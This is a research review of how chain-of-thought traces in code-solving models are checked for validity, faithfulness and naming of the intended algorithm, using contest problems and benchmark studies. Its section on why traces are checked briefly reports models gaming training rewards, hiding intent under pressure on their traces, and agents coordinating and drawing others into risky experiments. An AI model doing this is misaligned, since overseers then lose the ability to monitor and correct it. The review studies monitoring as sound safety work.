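# Faithfulness and algorithmic generalisation of chain-of-thought reasoning in code-solving models

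## What is compared when a reasoning trace is checked

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. On a programming problem, the trace usually restates the task, tries one or two approaches and settles on a plan, and then the model writes the program. The trace reads like an account of how the model arrived at the program. To check whether it is, a researcher has to compare it with the method the problem's author had in mind, the program, the rules of the algorithm, or the computation inside the model. The same trace can match one of these closely and another poorly.

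### Contest problems and their vocabulary

Much of the research uses problems from programming contests. A contest problem describes a task, states how large the input can get, and sets a time limit, often a second or two. Contestants submit a program, and the contest site runs it on hidden tests, inputs the contestants cannot see. The program passes only if it prints the right answer on every test within the time limit, so a correct program fails if it is too slow.

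Programmers compare the speeds of programs in big-O notation, which describes how the number of steps grows with the input size n, ignoring constant factors. If a program runs in O(n²) time, doubling the input roughly quadruples the work. O(n log n) grows only a little faster than n itself, because log n stays small. It is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1, which is about 17 when n is 100,000.

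Three families of methods are very common. Brute force tries every possible candidate. A greedy algorithm takes whatever looks best at each step and never revises a choice. Dynamic programming solves smaller versions of the problem, stores the results and builds the full answer from them. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Dynamic Programming* (2019) define it as "smart recursion plus memoization", where memoization means storing results so that the program doesn't have to compute them twice.

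### A running example: the longest increasing subsequence

The task is to find the length of the longest strictly increasing sequence that can remain after deleting any number of items from a list of n numbers, keeping the rest in order. For the list 4, 9, 5, 7, 2, 6 the answer is 3, since deleting 9, 2 and 6 leaves 4, 5, 7, and no increasing sequence of four exists.

Brute force is impractical beyond small lists because a list of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsequences, as Dartmouth's *Dynamic Programming* points out. That is 64 for this list and about 10³⁰ for a list of a hundred. A greedy rule that starts with the first number and takes every later number larger than the last one taken is fast but gives the wrong answer here. It takes 4, then 9, and stops at length 2 because no later number is larger than 9.

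For each position, the standard dynamic program stores the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends there. This value is 1 plus the largest value stored for any earlier, smaller number, or 1 if there is no such number. The answer is the largest stored value. The cp-algorithms page *Longest increasing subsequence* derives the program in full.

The faster method instead stores, for each length, the smallest number that ends any increasing subsequence of that length found so far. A new number replaces the first entry that is at least as large, or goes on the end if there is none. The table shows both methods on the six numbers.

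| Number read | Earlier, smaller numbers (stored value) | Longest subsequence ending here | Faster method: smallest endings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 (1) | 2 | 4, 9 |
| 5 | 4 (1) | 2 | 4, 5 |
| 7 | 4 (1), 5 (2) | 3 | 4, 5, 7 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 2, 5, 7 |
| 6 | 4 (1), 5 (2), 2 (1) | 3 | 2, 5, 6 |

When the program reads 5, for instance, 5 replaces 9, because a pair that ends in 5 is easier to extend than a pair that ends in 9. The record stays in increasing order, so the program can find the right entry by binary search. It looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the place, and repeats. The final record is 2, 5, 6, and its length gives the answer, 3. Only the length is meaningful, because the entries need not form a subsequence of the list. Here they do not, since 2 comes after 5 in the list.

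The dynamic program compares every number with every earlier one, which takes 15 comparisons here and n(n−1)/2 in general, so it runs in O(n²) time. Binary search reduces this to O(n log n). For 100,000 numbers, the dynamic program needs about 5 billion comparisons and binary search needs fewer than 2 million. An author who wants contestants to find the faster method can therefore allow large inputs. Dovgal notes in *Binary search done right* that the problem's "medium" rating on the practice site LeetCode corresponds to the quadratic solution, and that the faster one would be rated "hard".

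Sources differ even on what to call the faster method. Both cp-algorithms and Princeton's course notes *My Dynamic Precept* (2025) present it as an improved dynamic program, while teaching notes from Northeastern call it greedy.

### What training rewards

Reasoning models learn to write long traces mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each time writing a trace and then an answer. An automatic checker scores the answer, for example by running code on tests. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This is called outcome-based training because the reward depends only on the answer.

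Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe two published recipes of this kind in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers rewarded correct answers and the right output format without directly considering what the trace contained, and Kimi K1.5's developers judged traces largely by whether they led to a correct answer. Neither recipe uses the existing methods for grading individual steps. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) write in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that the DeepSeek formulation spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), so a mistake in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the insight that solved the problem. If a program correctly prints 3 as the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the attempt earns the full reward whether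 or not 2, 5, 6, the subsequence given in the trace, is correct.

Developers usually aim not to grade traces, but they do not leave them entirely alone. DeepSeek gave the released version of R1 extra training partly to stop its traces from mixing English and Chinese. OpenAI aims not to grade traces during reinforcement learning, but disclosed in 2026 that it had done so by accident for several models. It found no clear loss in how well people could monitor them, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected two other models.

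### Five separate questions

A researcher who checks a trace may be asking any of the following:

1. Does the trace name the intended algorithm, that is, the method the problem's author designed it to call for?
2. Does the program implement the method that the trace settled on?
3. Are the steps in the trace valid?
4. Did the trace drive the answer?
5. Does the method carry over to new problems?

Naming is the easiest to check on a large scale. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in traces on problems from the contest site Codeforces. Validity and faithfulness need more careful definitions because people often confuse them.

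In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of the domain and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. Checking validity requires only the trace and the problem, so anyone can recompute a claim such as "the longest subsequence ending at 7 has length 3" without access to the model. The trace has to be checked even when the final answer is correct, because a correct answer can come with an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on synthetic school arithmetic, using only valid traces, and then used a program to check the traces the models wrote. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations, the most included in training, and 31.6% on problems with 23 operations.

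Nwadike and colleagues define a trace as faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on to reach its answer. To test this, they propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If it does not, the trace is weak evidence about what the model computed. It may be a rationalisation, a plausible account produced to fit an answer the model had already reached. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) lists this among the known failures, along with traces that leave out the true source of a decision. How much a trace may leave out is contested. Nwadike and colleagues cite an argument by Zaman and Srivastava (2025) that many tests require a trace to mention every influence on the answer, and so treat an incomplete trace as if it had played no part in producing the answer.

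In the running example, the answers to these questions can vary freely. An author might intend the binary-search method but allow only 5,000 numbers, so few that the quadratic program also passes.

One model correctly works through the quadratic recurrence in its trace and writes the matching double loop. When a researcher alters the recurrence in the trace, the program changes accordingly. The trace is valid and faithful, but counting algorithm names would score it as a miss because it doesn't use the intended algorithm.

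Another model names binary search, explains it correctly and submits a program that implements it. But the model may have memorised the program, which takes about ten lines in the USACO Guide, a training site for contestants, and appears on many other pages. When the researcher replaces the explanation with the quadratic recurrence, the model still writes the same binary-search program. The original trace was therefore a rationalisation, even though it named the right algorithm, every step was sound and the program matched it.

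The program can also differ from the plan. A trace may describe a binary search while the code below it uses a double loop, which is still fast enough to pass with 5,000 numbers. A trace may also contain an invalid step, such as the claim that the final record 2, 5, 6 is the subsequence itself, even though the program prints the correct length. Such a trace could still be faithful, and if it is, the mistake will show up when a problem asks for the subsequence and not just its length.

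Testing whether a model's algorithm carries over requires new problems. If the task allows equal neighbours, so that 3, 3 counts as a run of length 2, a new number must overwrite the first entry strictly larger than itself, instead of the first entry at least as large. The change is small, but a model that merely reproduces the familiar program will miss it and answer 1. If the task asks how many longest increasing subsequences there are, cp-algorithms notes that the binary-search approach no longer works, while the quadratic program needs only an extra counter. A model could pass every other check on the original problem and still fail both variants, or it could solve both even though its traces have no effect on its answers.

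### Why anyone checks

The most ordinary reason to check a trace is debugging. Nwadike and colleagues object to scoring models on final answers alone because a score gives little help in finding what went wrong on a particular problem. A trace seems to offer that help. If a program fails on lists with repeated numbers and the trace treats equal numbers as increasing, the programmer knows which line to look at. This works only if the program follows the trace. Someone who wants to correct the model as well as the program also needs the trace to be faithful, or they will spend effort on a passage that had no effect on the model's output.

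Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment by their own group with people who could not verify the model's answers. Seeing the trace, or a summary of it, made participants trust the model more whether or not it was right, and they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. A fluent trace that nobody has checked may likewise make a code reviewer more likely to accept wrong code than no trace would.

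The third use of traces is to search for misbehaviour. Models in training sometimes find ways to collect the reward without doing the task, and OpenAI reports that they often state the plan in the trace, in words such as "Let's hack". In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the traces of a stronger model working on coding tasks. They found that this can catch such behaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. OpenAI also warns that strong pressure on the trace itself can teach a model to hide its intent and carry on misbehaving. Investigators also read traces after the fact. Puduppully and colleagues point to a 2026 inquiry by the evaluator METR, which used the raw traces of a large group of agents to work out how they had coordinated and how they had drawn other agents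 into risky experiments.

Monitoring has different requirements from debugging. A monitor needs the intent to appear in the text, so faithfulness matters a great deal, while arithmetic errors around the stated intent hardly matter.

### The dispute over reading traces as reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues want the field to replace the term "reasoning traces" with "intermediate tokens". They accept that writing these tokens improves accuracy, but they object to users reading them as an account of how the model reached its answer. Training rewards the answer and guarantees nothing about the steps, and a model that has learned from human writing will produce an "aha" or a "wait" whether or not it corresponds to anything. In their maze experiments, training on traces that belonged to other mazes did not hurt accuracy and sometimes raised it. They suggest that the tokens may work as an addition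 to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, and that they need not make sense to people. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, shares some of this doubt. He says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that reinforcement learning probably gives models no incentive to write faithful traces.

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, writing for a safety team at Google DeepMind, grant that traces are frequently unfaithful but say this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without one. On hard tasks the model needs the trace to get the answer, so the trace should be informative. The theoretical reason is that a transformer, the design underlying most language models, does a fixed amount of sequential computation for each token, as Nwadike and colleagues explain, so a calculation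 that needs more steps has to pass through the text. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, similarly says that traces carry no guarantee of accuracy but often correlate meaningfully with a model's high-level reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further in Quanta Magazine, saying that the model reasons as a human would and that some well-known negative results came from a quirk of now-obsolete models.

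*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens are an important part of the process but do not faithfully explain the computation, even though people can sometimes read them as logical steps.

The argument from necessity is a good one, but as Shah and Farquhar acknowledge, it shows only that the relevant information must be somewhere in the text, not that people can understand it. Puduppully and colleagues produced a case where people could not. They scrambled roughly the first 30% of the sentences in every training trace. The model trained on these traces solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace, yet none of the traces it wrote were valid. Its traces helped it solve problems even though no checker could follow them. These were very small models, deliberately trained on garbled text, so the result shows that this can happen but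 is little evidence of how often it happens in the models people use.

The necessity argument implies that, for contest problems, traces should matter least on textbook tasks like the longest increasing subsequence, where a model can recall the program, and most on unfamiliar problems with many dependent steps. The maze experiments seem to suggest the opposite, since valid traces were less closely linked to correct solutions on unfamiliar mazes. Both can be true because Shah and Farquhar's claim is about faithfulness, while the maze experiments measured validity.

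## Establishing which algorithm a problem calls for

Judging whether a trace names the intended algorithm requires a reference answer. Researchers can get one from the contest site's labels, the editorial (the official written explanation of the solution) or the limits on input size. They can also write new problems that each require exactly one algorithm. These sources sometimes disagree, and many problems have several correct algorithms.

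### Working from the input limits

A modern computer performs hundreds of millions of simple operations per second, so the largest allowed n and the time limit together show which running times are feasible. For a one-second limit, a common rule of thumb is that O(n³) is feasible for n up to about 500, O(n²) up to about 5,000 and O(n log n) up to about a million. The USACO Guide lists similar bounds and calls them conservative, since a program that exceeds them may still pass.

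Changing only the input limit can change a problem's intended algorithm. Suppose the longest increasing subsequence problem allows n up to 2,000. A rough estimate for the double loop, ignoring the usual factor of one half, is n² or 4 million steps, which take a small fraction of a second. If the problem's author raises the limit to 200,000, the double loop needs 40 billion steps, or 100 seconds at 400 million steps per second, and fails. The binary-search method needs about 200,000 × 17.6, or 3.5 million steps, which is fewer than the double loop needed at the smaller limit.

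Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *AlgoBench*, use such changes to turn known problems into new ones. For problems of this type, they tried six limits between 2,000 and 200,000 and found the models' success rate fell mainly between 10,000 and 50,000. A drop there is expected, because a quadratic program goes from 100 million steps to 2.5 billion over that range. The size of the drop is less certain, because the authors fully verified five of their seven models on only 11 problems.

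The slow program should be run, because an estimate can wrongly predict that it will fail. When Song and colleagues raised the input limits on 240 candidate problems, the original solution still passed on 55 of them. A quadratic program can run faster than estimated if its inner loop is very simple, and it can also pass if none of the hidden tests comes close to the maximum size.

Input limits may rule out one method but still allow several others. When n can be as large as 200,000, a contestant can use binary search, or keep the quadratic program's recurrence and look up the best earlier value in a tree. Both approaches take O(n log n) time. When n is at most 2,000, the quadratic program also passes.

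Limits also don't rule out a method that is fast but wrong, such as the greedy rule that takes every larger number. Only the tests can catch such a method, and they sometimes miss it. Song and colleagues designed a knapsack problem, in which the task is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit, to require dynamic programming. But the models' programs passed the tests with a greedy rule that ranks items by value per unit of weight.

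### How Codeforces problems get their labels

On Codeforces, contestants with a high enough contest rating can edit the labels, which the site calls tags, but the exact threshold is unclear. In a thread started by Radin_Zahedi, a reply gives the threshold as 1900, for problems the contestant has solved. Another user, takopi, says it is 2100 and complains that Codeforces does not officially disclose such limits.

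A problem can carry several labels because its solution combines several techniques, or because different people solved it in different ways. Contestants disagree about whether the second reason is legitimate. In 2022 kristevalex complained that one user kept deleting the label "2-sat" from a problem while someone else kept restoring it. (2-SAT is the task of satisfying many yes-or-no conditions, each involving two choices.) kristevalex wanted labels to help people find practice problems on a topic. Someone replied that labels can also record alternative solutions, and that people should be more careful about removing a label than adding one.

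In January 2025, Mindeveloped, another Codeforces user, reviewed the seven labels on a hard graph problem. "Dsu" (a structure that tracks which points are connected), "graphs" and "shortest paths" seemed right to Mindeveloped, and "dp" (dynamic programming) was defensible because the editorial supported it. "Binary search" appeared to come from the easy version of the problem, whose limits allow a method that is too slow for the hard version. "Sortings" referred to a minor preparatory step, and "brute force" made no sense to Mindeveloped. A commenter then pointed out a different use of binary search that works on the hard version, though a simpler method also passes.

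A model that names binary search on this problem would match a label even if it had found the use that is too slow instead of the valid one. Conversely, a correct method would count as a mistake if no contestant had added it as a label.

Many labels don't name a method. "Graphs" and "strings", for example, describe the input. *AlgoSimBench* (Li and Mooney, 2025) charts the most frequent Codeforces labels, and "implementation" and "math" come first. "Implementation" usually means that the hard part is writing the program carefully. "Math" can refer to a counting argument, a formula or a fact about prime numbers. Almost any trace is compatible with either label.

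Li and Mooney consider even "dynamic programming" too general a label, so they collected finer ones from four contestant communities. One of the finer labels, "Longest Increasing Subsequence", identifies the running example exactly but doesn't distinguish the quadratic program from the binary-search one. A researcher needs the problem's limits to make that distinction.

### Editorials and purpose-written problems

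An editorial describes the algorithm and explains why it is correct. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) collects editorials written by each problem's setter or tester, which makes them the best evidence of the intended solution. But an editorial may describe only one solution, so a model that departs from it could still be right. Because editorials are prose, someone also has to judge whether two descriptions amount to the same method.

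Problems written for a single algorithm avoid much of this work. For *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experienced contestants wrote more than 3,000 such problems covering 27 algorithms, because contest problems often mix several algorithms and a failure then doesn't show which one the model lacks. A model is also less likely to have seen the solution to a new problem, whereas *CPRet* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports a growing number of duplicates and near-duplicates among contest problems. Whoever writes the problem still has to choose limits that rule out slower methods.

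### How many algorithms solve the same problem

In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) looked for algorithmic differences among correct C++ programs that people submitted to contest sites. For each of 7,623 problems, they used automatic similarity measures and language models to select two programs that differed as much as possible. They then had a language model label each program's general approach, techniques and data structures.

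| Most general difference between the two programs | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General approach, such as greedy or dynamic programming | 3,276 | 43% |
| Technique within the same approach | 2,000 | 26% |
| Data structure only | 1,672 | 22% |
| No difference in labels | 675 | 9% |

If these labels are roughly right, a reference answer that gives only one general approach would be incomplete for at least four problems in ten. The share could be higher, because only one pair per problem was labelled, or lower, if the language model gave different labels to programs that work the same way.

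The Vendi score estimates how varied a set of programs is. It is calculated from a table of similarities between every two programs as exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the table's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. The score is 1 if all the programs are identical, and 2 if they form two equal groups, identical within each group and completely unlike across groups. Human solutions scored 14.27 on average, and the best of 24 models scored 4.84, even though each model had 50 attempts per problem and the median problem had only 25 human solutions.

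This doesn't mean that people use 14 algorithms per problem. Six pairs of programs that do the same thing in different code had an average similarity of only 0.87, where 1 means identical. At that similarity, 25 versions of a single algorithm would score about 2.2. Some of the gap between people and models probably comes from coding style, because the human programs have many authors.

Models also tended to use whichever of the two selected approaches was more popular among people, with a correlation of about 0.7. This result matters more for reading traces, because a model can match a problem's label by choosing the usual method without working out why the problem calls for it.

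It is difficult to decide when two programs use different algorithms. Jangra and Muresan asked six language models to grade 100 pairs of programs. The models ranked the pairs similarly but set different thresholds for calling two algorithms different. Jangra and Muresan also cite an earlier study in which agreement between human annotators fell from 0.58 to 0.25 as the programs' text became less similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

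Zhang and Lu's *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) offers a more exact test: run both programs and compare their intermediate results. This could tell apart the two programs from the running example, which print the same answer but store different values along the way. In the paper's experiments, pairs that solved a problem by the same steps in different code received the maximum similarity score of 1. As Jangra and Muresan point out, the test works only where programs have intermediate results that can be lined up, which many contest problems don't offer.

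When several algorithms are valid, a model's choice can depend on wording that has nothing to do with the problem. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) gave models 11 tasks with several correct solutions and varied details of the prompt over 46,535 runs. For tree traversal (visiting every item in a branching structure), 89% of classified programs used recursion when the prompt stressed readability, and none did when it stressed saving memory. Memory and readability are relevant to the choice of algorithm, but changing irrelevant details (team names, project codes and colour themes) also shifted the share of programs using a given algorithm by 26 percentage points on average, though at least half of the cases showed no shift.

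Some of these shifts are due to chance. The reported figures are the largest shift in each case, usually from five runs per prompt, and repeated runs of an identical prompt produced more than one algorithm about 17% of the time. Whatever the cause of the shifts, a single program is weak evidence of which algorithm a model identifies as the one a problem requires. Narula and colleagues found that naming the algorithm in the prompt was the most reliable way to control which one the model used.

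### How well models recognise the algorithm

A researcher with thousands of problems may want a language model to supply the reference answers. Li and Mooney's benchmark gives some idea of how reliable that would be. In each of its 402 questions, the model reads a contest problem and picks which of four others needs the most similar algorithm, so guessing would score 25%. The correct option has exactly the same fine-grained labels as the original but a very different story. The three wrong options share no labels with the original and were chosen for their similar wording.

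The best of 12 models, o3-mini, scored 65.9% when it saw only the problem statements, and the average was 45.1%. When o3-mini wrote a program for each problem and then compared the programs, it scored 75.1%. Comparing programs helped even when most of them were wrong. Qwen3-4B solved only 16% of the problems, but comparing its own programs raised its score from 43.3% to 53.9%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

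A problem's difficulty rating had no statistically significant correlation with the models' error rate (−0.15). The type of algorithm mattered more. Models recognised shortest-path problems easily but had more trouble with dynamic programming, which appears in many different settings. Li and Mooney conclude that recognising an algorithm and solving the problem are fairly independent abilities.

Some of the errors may come from the reference labels. No model scored above 72.6% even when given correct human programs, so either the models are poor at comparing programs or some of the labels do not describe the programs well. Both are reasons not to ask a model to label a problem from its statement alone. It should at least be given a correct solution, and a person should check a sample of its labels.

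### Recording a set of acceptable algorithms

The practical rule is to record every acceptable algorithm with its running time, along with the methods that the limits exclude. Song and colleagues keep a similar record for each of their problems, with the required time and memory, the running times that are too slow, and the expected and forbidden algorithms. For the running example, with a limit of about a second, the record would look like this:

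| Method | Running time | n up to 2,000 | n up to 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every subsequence | at least 2ⁿ | Too slow | Too slow |
| Take every larger number | O(n) | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Double loop | O(n²) | Acceptable, 4 million steps | Too slow, 40 billion steps |
| Binary search on smallest endings | O(n log n) | Acceptable, about 22,000 steps | Acceptable, about 3.5 million steps |
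| Same recurrence with a tree lookup | O(n log n) | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The editorial is a good place to start the list of methods, and the problem's labels and accepted human submissions can suggest additions. The researcher should run a method on an input of the maximum size before marking it as too slow. If a trace names a method that isn't on the list, they should check whether that method is correct and fast enough before counting it as an error.

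The record should also describe algorithms as the table does. If it contains only the label "greedy" or only "dynamic programming", a trace that describes the binary-search method perfectly could be marked wrong because of the name it uses.

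## Counting algorithm names in the trace

The easiest way to compare a trace with the intended algorithm is to search the text for algorithm names. A computer can search thousands of traces in seconds, using only the traces and the problems' labels. Xu and colleagues did this for six models and concluded that language models are poor at analysing algorithms. Their counts are weak evidence for that conclusion, because for every problem far more of the possible labels are wrong than right, and because many of the labels are ordinary words.

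### The problems, the models and the text

Most of the study, which Xu and colleagues published in conference proceedings in March 2026, is about coding style. They searched GitHub repositories for signs that human programmers are picking up habits common in model-written code, such as longer variable names. A separate part of the study uses the label counts to examine whether models' reasoning includes the algorithm a problem's author intended.

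The problems come from Code4Bench, a collection of Codeforces problems with human submissions from before 2020. Code4Bench has no algorithm labels, so the researchers added the ones from Codeforces, 36 in all. They tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The models wrote programs in Python and in C/C++. In one condition, a model received only the problem description. In the other, it also received a human program that had passed all the tests, with instructions to revise it.

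The label counts cannot cover the study's subset of 200 problems, because the researchers requested only code for that subset and recorded no reasoning. The subset has 50 problems from each of four bands of Codeforces difficulty ratings: 800–1199, 1200–1599, 1600–1999, and 2000 and above. With one trace for each of 200 problems, every rate would be a multiple of 0.5%, but the published rates include figures such as 18.28%. All the Python rates fit a total of 1,198 problems, and all the C/C++ rates fit 2,239. The study's tally of labels also suggests a larger set, since 849 problems carry the label "implementation".

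It is less clear which text the researchers searched. Xu and colleagues told all six models to give step-by-step reasoning under a "Reasoning" heading and then the program under a "Code" heading. The counts probably cover the "Reasoning" section, because four of the models are ordinary chat models that produce no other reasoning. The other two, Qwen3-32B and the DeepSeek model, are reasoning models, and their "Reasoning" section may be a tidy explanation that follows a much longer trace. If so, the counts leave out many of the approaches that those two models tried and dropped.

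### How the scoring works

Let T be the set of all labels, A_q the labels that problem q carries, and R_q the labels named in the reasoning. The study defines two scores for each problem:

match(q) = 1 if A_q ∩ R_q is not empty, and 0 otherwise

error(q) = 1 if (T ∖ A_q) ∩ R_q is not empty, and 0 otherwise

A trace scores a match if it names at least one of the problem's labels, and an error if it names at least one label the problem does not have. The match rate and error rate are the averages of these scores over all problems. A trace can count towards both, so the two rates need not add up to 100%.

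For example, the longest increasing subsequence problem with n up to 2,000 might have "dp" as its only label. A trace might read: "Brute force would have to try 2ⁿ subsequences, which is far too slow. Dynamic programming works. For each position, store the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends there." If the search treats "dynamic programming" and "dp" as the same name, R_q is {brute force, dp} and A_q is {dp}. Both sets contain "dp", so match(q) = 1. "Brute force" is in R_q but not in A_q, so error(q) = 1. The trace raises the error rate even though everything in it is correct, including its reason for rejecting brute force.

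Other traces on the same problem would score as follows.

| What the trace does | Is the method correct? | match(q) | error(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects brute force, then chooses dynamic programming | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the same recurrence without naming it | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Names binary search and explains the faster method | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Names dynamic programming, but takes every number larger than the last one taken | No | 1 | 0 |

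The only trace with a perfect score uses the greedy rule, which gives the wrong answer.

### What Xu and colleagues found

The table gives the match rate and then the error rate for each model, in percent.

| Model | Python, description only | Python, human solution supplied | C/C++, description only | C/C++, human solution supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 18.3 / 25.5 | 13.1 / 16.4 | 26.9 / 34.0 | 25.6 / 23.8 |
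| Gemma 3 27B | 10.7 / 17.3 | 12.9 / 15.8 | 16.0 / 19.8 | 23.5 / 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.8 / 20.2 | 13.0 / 14.9 | 28.0 / 30.6 | 31.0 / 25.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.5 / 29.3 | 16.4 / 23.2 | 38.1 / 49.8 | 29.8 / 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.6 / 15.6 | 12.3 / 12.3 | 21.8 / 21.8 | 22.7 / 16.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.1 / 15.6 | 9.9 / 12.4 | 21.1 / 23.6 | 23.6 / 19.0 |

When the models saw only the description, every model's error rate was higher than its match rate in both languages, though Gemini's rates in C/C++ differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. GPT-4.1 had the highest match and error rates, at 38.14% and 49.75% in C/C++. With a human solution supplied, the match rate was higher than the error rate for all six models in C/C++. In Python, the error rate was higher for five models, and the two rates were equal for Gemini.

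Xu and colleagues think the high error rates suggest that models explore more wrong approaches than right ones, probably because they rely on a few mainstream algorithms. They also say that giving a model a human solution lowers both the error rate and the match rate in most cases, since the model can then imitate and refine the solution. The error rate fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the match rate fell in only seven, and in C/C++ it rose for four of the six models.

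The two rates also give a lower bound on the share of traces that named no label. Qwen3-32B's Python rates add up to less than 44%, so at least 56% of its traces neither matched a label nor made an error. For Llama 4 Maverick in Python, the figure is at least 72%. Most of the missed matches in these cases therefore come from traces that named no label. The rates don't show why a trace named none. The model may never have considered an algorithm, it may have described one in other words, or the problem may have been simple enough not to need one.

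### The effects of difficulty and language

Both rates generally rise with difficulty. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 without a human solution. The problem counts are the ones that fit the published percentages.

| Difficulty rating | Python problems | Python match / error (%) | C/C++ problems | C/C++ match / error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1199 | 368 | 6.3 / 14.1 | 386 | 13.2 / 15.8 |
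| 1200–1599 | 385 | 22.3 / 27.8 | 428 | 27.6 / 29.4 |
| 1600–1999 | 318 | 35.2 / 36.5 | 571 | 45.2 / 48.2 |
| 2000 and above | 119 | 40.3 / 61.3 | 854 | 50.0 / 76.3 |

The other models follow roughly the same pattern, with exceptions. For instance, the DeepSeek model's match rate in Python falls from 23.9% to 17.6% between the last two bands.

Xu and colleagues suggest that harder problems may activate algorithmic reasoning more effectively. That is possible, but the match rate can't also measure how well models analyse algorithms, since models solve fewer of the harder problems. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) gives pass rates by label and difficulty for two other models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On dynamic programming, GPT-4o solved 60% of easy problems, 47% of medium ones and none of the hard ones, while Claude solved 87%, 73% and 20%. A simpler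 explanation for the rising match rate is that easy problems often need no named technique, so a model can explain how to solve one by describing a loop and a condition.

Match and error rates were also higher in C/C++ than in Python for every model. Xu and colleagues think models may favour algorithmic reasoning in C++ and practical implementation in Python. But the two languages cover different problems, and 38% of the C/C++ problems are in the hardest band, compared with 10% of the Python ones. This is probably because the researchers needed an accepted human program in the same language for each problem, and fewer people solve very hard problems in Python, which is slower.

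The table makes it possible to correct for this. Weighting GPT-4.1's four C/C++ match rates by the Python shares of each band gives

0.309 × 13.2 + 0.324 × 27.6 + 0.267 × 45.2 + 0.100 × 50.0 ≈ 30%.

The same calculation for errors gives about 35%. GPT-4.1's actual Python rates are 22.5% for matches and 29.3% for errors, so difficulty accounts for about half of the gap in match rates and nearly three-quarters of the gap in error rates. The programming language may explain the rest, or the problems may differ in other ways within each band. Finding out would require giving the models the same problems in both languages.

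### How often wrong labels would turn up by chance

An error rate above the match rate looks bad for a model, but there are many more ways to make an error than to score a match. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 10 labels and every problem carries 2 of them. Suppose also that a trace names each label independently, with probability c for each correct label and w for each wrong one. The trace misses both correct labels with probability (1 − c)² and avoids all eight wrong ones with probability (1 − w)⁸, so

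match rate = 1 − (1 − c)²

error rate = 1 − (1 − w)⁸

On Python, Qwen3-32B had a match rate of 18.28% and an error rate of 25.46%. Solving the two equations gives c ≈ 9.6% and w ≈ 3.6%. On these assumptions, the model is 2.7 times as likely to name any given correct label as any given wrong one, even though its error rate is higher than its match rate. If it had named each of the ten labels with probability 9.6%, its error rate would have been about 55%.

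The set sizes here are assumed. The study's set is larger, with 36 labels, and its label counts add up to about three per problem. The table repeats the calculation with those figures. Each cell gives c, then w, then the ratio of c to w.

| Model and condition | 10 labels, 2 correct | 36 labels, 3 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Python, description only | 9.6%, 3.6%, 2.7 times | 6.5%, 0.9%, 7.3 times |
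| Qwen3-32B, C/C++, description only | 14.5%, 5.1%, 2.9 times | 9.9%, 1.3%, 7.9 times |
| GPT-4.1, C/C++, description only | 21.3%, 8.2%, 2.6 times | 14.8%, 2.1%, 7.2 times |
| GPT-4.1, C/C++, human solution supplied | 16.2%, 3.9%, 4.1 times | 11.1%, 1.0%, 11.5 times |

The exact ratio depends heavily on the assumed numbers, but its direction is fairly secure. For the Qwen3-32B Python rates, c is larger than w whenever wrong labels outnumber correct ones by more than about three to two. In C/C++, GPT-4.1 names more correct labels than Qwen3-32B, but it also names more wrong ones in about the same proportion. GPT-4.1 may simply name more algorithms, whereas Xu and colleagues take its frequent use of algorithm names, especially "dp", as a sign that its algorithmic thinking is the best of the six models.

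The calculation still favours the models too much because it treats all labels as equally common. A trace containing only the word "implementation" would match 849 of roughly 2,239 problems, or 38%, which equals GPT-4.1's match rate in C/C++. Such a trace would have an error rate of 62%, compared with 50% for GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 does better, but not by much.

### Methods that a model considers and rejects

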